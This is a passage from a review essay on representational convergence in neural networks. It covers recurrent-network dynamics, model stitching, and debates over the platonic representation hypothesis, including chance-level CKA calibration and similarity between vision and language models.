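Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for why the weights move apart while the dynamics converge. The first uses a task's intrinsic dimension, the smallest dimension a subspace of the possible weights can have and still contain a solution. They suggest that harder tasks have a higher intrinsic dimension, so each solution occupies a thinner slice of a larger space and the solutions lie further apart. For example, two points that differ by 1 along each of $k$ perpendicular directions are $\sqrt k$ apart, so the distance grows with the number of directions. But solutions in thin slices can still be close together, so this explanation also needs evidence about where the solutions lie.

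The second explanation is that harder tasks require more feature learning. A lazy network can solve an easy task with the random features it started with, but a harder task forces it to change them. Networks that move further from different random starting points can end up further apart.

Two measurements support this account. Training on harder tasks produced larger changes in both the weights and the neural tangent kernel, which describes how small changes to the weights affect the network's outputs.

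To test whether feature learning itself has these effects, the researchers kept the task the same and varied a number $\gamma$ that divides the network's output. The larger $\gamma$ is, the more the network must change internally to produce the same answers. Stronger feature learning made the dynamics more alike and the weights less alike, just as harder tasks did. But it made the errors on longer sequences more varied. In every task except flip-flop memory, these errors also became larger on average, perhaps because the networks had fitted the training conditions too closely.

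This result complicates the case for the contravariance principle. Changing $\gamma$ does not change the task or which solutions satisfy it, yet the dynamics still converge. Harder tasks may therefore make networks more alike partly by changing how they learn. But feature learning cannot explain the whole effect, because it made behaviour on longer sequences more varied, while harder tasks made it less varied.

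The experiments also covered network size and two penalties on the weights:

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Wider network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Sparsity or low-rank penalty | More alike | More alike | More alike |

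Wider networks were more alike at all three levels when the researchers held the strength of feature learning constant. Penalties that favour fewer connections or a simpler overall pattern of connections had the same effect, probably because they remove features the task does not need.

Without the control for feature learning, widening a network can make its dynamics less consistent, because wide networks tend to learn lazily. The result for width is compatible with Theiss and colleagues' finding that wider networks have more ways to compute the same function, because Theiss and colleagues analyzed which solutions exist, while Huang and colleagues measured which ones training finds. For the same reason, Huang and colleagues' sample could be missing the oscillating flip-flop solutions that Qian and Pehlevan found by penalizing similarity.

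### Different types of solution can hide in an average

An average distance does not show whether networks vary continuously or fall into separate types. Suppose that 50 networks are of two types, with a distance of 0 within each type and 1 between them. The average distance is 0.51 if there are 25 of each type, but only 0.18 if there are 45 of one and 5 of the other. A falling average could therefore mean that one type has become rarer, even if the two types still differ as much as before. Huang and colleagues leave to future work how difficulty affects the mix of types.

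The question matters because Turner and colleagues found distinct types of solution on nearly the same delayed discrimination task. They found four main types on another task, in which the network receives two pulses 20 to 50 steps apart and then has to wait the same interval before producing its own pulse.

Some networks solved the task with a kind of countdown. The first pulse started the countdown from the longest interval, and the second moved the network back to an earlier point. If the second pulse came too late, these networks responded before receiving it. Other networks used separate regions of their state space to time the two intervals. The difference did not affect their output on the training intervals, so a stricter error limit on those intervals alone would not necessarily exclude either type.

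Even a network with two units and four weights had several types of solution. Turner and colleagues trained 10,000 such networks to move from one state to another in a fixed time. Some settled near the target, some circled near it, and others passed through it before their activity died away. Part of the solution set was continuous, but other solutions formed isolated groups.

In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) found both shared and variable features across trained networks. They trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch between four rhythms, ranging from 4–7 to 30–50 cycles per second, after a brief cue. Training could also adjust how quickly each unit responded. They scored the networks only on how much of the power in their average activity fell within the right frequency range, so the task did not prescribe an internal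 mechanism.

In all the runs, the slowest rhythm had a largely separate population of units, but the overlap between the populations for the other three rhythms varied. The networks also differed in how they switched rhythms, which they could do by activating different units, shifting the average level of activity, or changing the units' relative timing so that some oscillations cancelled out. Networks trained on the same task therefore arrived at solutions that were only partly alike. Yamaguti and Nakamura compare this with a study by Pals and colleagues, in which networks solved one working-memory task in two different ways, depending on their starting weights and training settings.

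How strongly a task constrains a network's activity also depends on the readout. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) compares networks with small and large output weights. With small weights, the largest patterns of activity have to produce the output, and three networks trained on the same task had very similar dynamics apart from rotations. With large weights, much weaker activity can produce the output, so the task constrains the largest patterns less. Three such networks had visibly different dynamics, with the greatest differences on the flip-flop task.

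### Similar dynamics without similar representations

Huang and colleagues also compared the networks' representations directly, using a form of canonical correlation analysis that treats each moment's activity as a separate sample and ignores the order of the moments. By this measure, harder tasks did not consistently make networks more alike. Stronger feature learning, greater width and the penalties also lacked the consistent effects they had on the dynamics.

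The researchers say this is to be expected, because recurrent networks compute through changes in their activity over time, and networks with similar dynamics can still have different representational geometry. This is a reasonable defence of the contravariance principle as a claim about mechanisms. It helps the Anna Karenina argument less, because that argument concerns representations, and the usual evidence from large models comes from CKA and nearest-neighbour scores, which also ignore how activity develops over time. The added constraints made the networks' dynamics and their errors on longer sequences more alike, but did not reliably increase the similarity those scores measure, and made their weights less alike.

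## Whether more competent large models are more alike

Large models are too expensive to train thousands of times under controlled conditions, so researchers who want to know whether competence makes them alike have mostly compared existing models.

### Stitching better layers into weaker networks

The first results under the name "Anna Karenina" came from image classifiers. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same design but different random seeds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The designs included convolutional networks of several widths and depths and a vision transformer. They then stitched the early layers of one network in each pair to the late layers of the other. The error rose by at most about 3 percentage points, wherever they made the join. Networks trained on entirely different photographs from the same collection gave similar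 results.

Stitching a network trained with labels to networks that had learned their representations without labels lowered ImageNet accuracy by at most 5 points, so a large change in the training objective did not make the layers incompatible.

Stitching early layers from a network trained on 25,000 photographs into one trained on 10,000 raised the weaker network's accuracy. Early layers from wider networks and from networks trained for longer had the same effect. This was not guaranteed, because the better network could have learned features that the weaker one's late layers couldn't use.

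Another of their experiments suggests that demanding tasks were not the main cause. They trained some networks only to tell animals from objects, and others with up to half of the labels replaced at random. When the first half of these networks' layers replaced those of a standard network, it performed about as well as it did with its own. The replacement layers worked poorly only when all the labels were random. Useful early layers can come from an easy task or poor labels, perhaps because they depend more on the photographs and the network's design than on the task or labels. All these pairs shared an architecture, so the experiments show little about models built differently.

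### The 78 vision models and the score of 0.16

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different architectures, objectives and training data. They measured competence by how well each model transferred to a varied set of image tasks, grouped the models by their results, and calculated the average mutual nearest-neighbour score within each group. The more competent groups had higher scores, which they summed up as "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way".

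They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia photographs and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models. Better vision models also agreed more with language models. Agreement was highest for CLIP models, which learn from pictures and captions together, and fell when those models were trained further on ImageNet labels.

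The best score was only 0.16, which means that a photograph and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance.

### Similarity that comes from size

A larger model can score higher even if it has nothing in common with the model it is compared with. Suppose that the activations of two networks are independent random numbers, with *d* units in each layer and *n* inputs. Their linear CKA is then not zero but about

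$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 inputs, this gives a chance score of 0.11 for 128 units, 0.50 for 1,024 units and 0.89 for 8,192 units. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so in both networks each input resembles itself and hardly any other input, and the two tables of similarities look alike. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, which lowers the chance score, but not to zero.

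Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) describe this problem in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, along with a related one caused by depth. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the best match. Two models with 12 and 24 layers have 288 pairs of layers that could produce a high score, and doubling the depth of one model raises that to 576.

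To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each photograph has a random partner, then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold $\tau$ that chance exceeds only about 5 per cent of the time. The calibrated version of a score *s* is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

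Calibration can change which of two pairs of models looks more similar. If two small models have a raw similarity score of 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, their calibrated score is 0.20. If two large models have a raw score of 0.70 but the threshold is 0.65, their calibrated score is only 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, whose chance level does not depend on width, the correlation stayed near 0.85. But the models did not agree on how far away the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall geometry. They regard it as a refinement of the platonic hypothesis.

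### Is the global trend really gone?

Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration itself may have removed the trend. The threshold follows whichever pair of layers has the highest chance score, and in some model families this grows as fast as the best real match or faster. They calculated the rank correlation between the size of a language model and its CKA with vision models, averaged over 17 vision models:

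| Family of language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When layers were compared at a fixed depth instead of by searching for the best match, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families. The evidence is thin because it includes only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, but it means the loss of the trend in CKA does not rule out global convergence.

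The trend in neighbours is not entirely secure either. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme activations before comparing models. With this step, the middle layers of larger BLOOMZ models agreed more with vision models (correlations of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbours). When Shi and colleagues skipped this step and only scaled the vectors to equal length, the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92. A conclusion about convergence should not depend on such a choice without a good reason to prefer one option.

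Another test of global agreement uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models had more of these links in common, even after calibration. When the links also had to have similar lengths, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened. The paper concluded that models converge globally on which inputs are related, but much less on distances. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the local result. The remaining links matched more often than expected by chance, but with no clear trend as models got larger.

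### From a thousand photographs to 15 million

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement between models survives in larger samples. Among 1,024 photographs, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may simply be the other vehicles. Among millions, a vision model's nearest neighbours may be cars in the same pose, while a language model's may be captions that name the same make. For one vision model and one language model, the agreement score with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 image-caption pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger samples.

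The cross-modal score did not fall when the neighbourhood was always 1 per cent of the sample. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute the fall with a fixed ten neighbours at least partly to a change of scale, since matching ten neighbours among millions requires much finer distinctions than matching ten among a thousand. Both results are consistent with vision and language models agreeing on broad categories but disagreeing on the details within them.

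The link between competence and similarity also held only at the coarse scale. Among a million pairs, better language models no longer matched the vision model more closely on the ten nearest neighbours, but they did when the neighbourhood covered 1 per cent of the sample.

Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original comparison with 55 language models, including much newer ones. They measured competence with tests of science, general knowledge, logic and arithmetic. On these tests, the models that surpassed those in the original study did not continue its trend. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer ones' alignment worse than guessing their average would. The trend continued in part when competence was measured by how well models predicted text or chose a plausible continuation of a passage, which is close to what language models learn in training.

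Short captions might explain the ceiling. Huh and colleagues found that fuller captions raised the score. Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. At that point, CKA between vision and language models was 83 to 92 per cent as high as between vision models. On a stricter measure, which ranks all pairs of photographs by similarity, the figure was only 51 to 58 per cent. Information missing from the captions therefore explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

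Part of this dispute is about whether the similarities or the differences between models are more worth studying. Phillip Isola, one of the MIT researchers, told Quanta Magazine that studying how models differ "somehow has less explanatory power" than finding what they have in common. Others, including Efros, a co-author of *Back into Plato's Cave*, consider the differences a more productive subject. Efros said of the MIT researchers, "I think they're wrong". Isola's view is a reason to look for common structure, but it is not evidence of how much exists.

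### Language models that agree most where they fail

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that language models were more alike on problems few of them solved than on problems most of them solved. One might expect the reverse if competence made models alike. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions to 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The average CKA between models was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Two models with about 70 billion parameters showed a similar gap.

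Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. This is the Anna Karenina argument applied to one subject, although they proposed it only after seeing the result. The gap was negligible on common-sense problems, so the evidence for the reversal comes mainly from the problems on science and misconceptions.

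They also divided each model's layers at the point where a linear readout could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models encode problems alike but reason about them differently.

The measurements don't establish that much. Late layers prepare the next token, and the models have different vocabularies, so their late layers could differ even if the models reached the answer in the same way. Two layers can also have a low CKA and still be linearly equivalent. Each group contained only about 200 problems, while such models typically have thousands of units per layer. Chance similarity is highest when units far outnumber problems, and Usama and Chang did not subtract it.

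Their results still count against treating a high CKA as a sign of competence. The Anna Karenina argument is about models that are competent overall, so it does not predict that models will be most alike on the inputs they handle best. But if models are just as similar on problems they fail, something other than success on those problems must explain the similarity.

### What strong models share besides competence

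Strong models tend to have similar architectures, learn from overlapping collections of web data and go through similar training. This alone can produce a correlation between competence and similarity. Suppose two models have a similarity score of 0.4 if they share a training recipe and 0.1 if they do not, however competent they are. Ten strong models that all use one recipe will average 0.4 across all pairs, while ten weak models split evenly between two recipes will average 0.23.

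Huh and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that researchers' shared preferences and the hardware available to them may have pushed models towards similar designs. The stitching experiments avoid the problem by keeping the architecture fixed, so they cannot show that different architectures converge.

Some evidence suggests that shared data makes models more alike. Usama and Chang cite work by Zeyu Li and colleagues that identifies overlap in datasets and tasks as a cause of similarity. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that concepts on related topics formed clear clusters in three of the four language models it examined, but synonyms in unfamiliar wording did so in only one. This pattern is more consistent with models learning which words occur together in the same texts than with their all arriving at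 the same meanings, though four models are too few to settle the matter.

Scientific models provide a more varied comparison, because some take molecules as strings of symbols and others as positions of atoms. MIT researchers compared 59 such models and found similar representations of molecules, materials and proteins, according to The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data are learning the same internal picture*. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a similar result for seven models that simulate atoms. Shared web text cannot explain these similarities, but molecules obey the same chemistry in every dataset, so the similarities could reflect regularities in the inputs as well as what the tasks require.

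Even without these confounders, a correlation between competence and similarity would not show that models become alike because their tasks rule out other representations. Models usually become more competent through more data, more parameters or longer training, and any of these could make them more alike even if their tasks stay the same. In the experiments with recurrent networks, stronger feature learning made the dynamics converge even though the task did not change. To test the argument on large models, researchers would have to vary only the tasks and keep the data, size and training fixed, as Park came close to doing with the map of cities.

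A high similarity score also doesn't show what the shared structure represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the platonic hypothesis has no criterion for what a representation represents, so researchers risk mistaking a spurious correlation for a shared picture of reality. It suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need to analyze how models use their representations in tasks. The Anna Karenina argument already defines a competent representation by its use, but CKA and nearest-neighbour scores do not measure use.

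### Are weak models weak in their own ways?

The Anna Karenina argument restricts only how competent models represent the world, so weak models may also be alike. For example, two models that store only latitude fail every question about longitude in the same way. Weak models have more possible representations, but their design or training may still lead them to the same few.

In Huh and colleagues' comparison, the weaker vision models did differ more from one another. Usama and Chang found the reverse for language models, which became less alike as training made them competent. Their average CKA fell from 0.864 before any training to 0.612 after it, and their share of common neighbours fell from 0.592 to 0.435.

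The two results can both be correct. The language models were all transformers, and an untrained transformer preserves many of the similarities in its input, whatever its random weights. The 78 vision models had more varied designs, so the weak ones may have differed because their designs did. Bansal and colleagues' networks with noisy labels fit this explanation. They were poor classifiers, but they had the same design as the good networks, and their early layers were interchangeable with those of the good networks.
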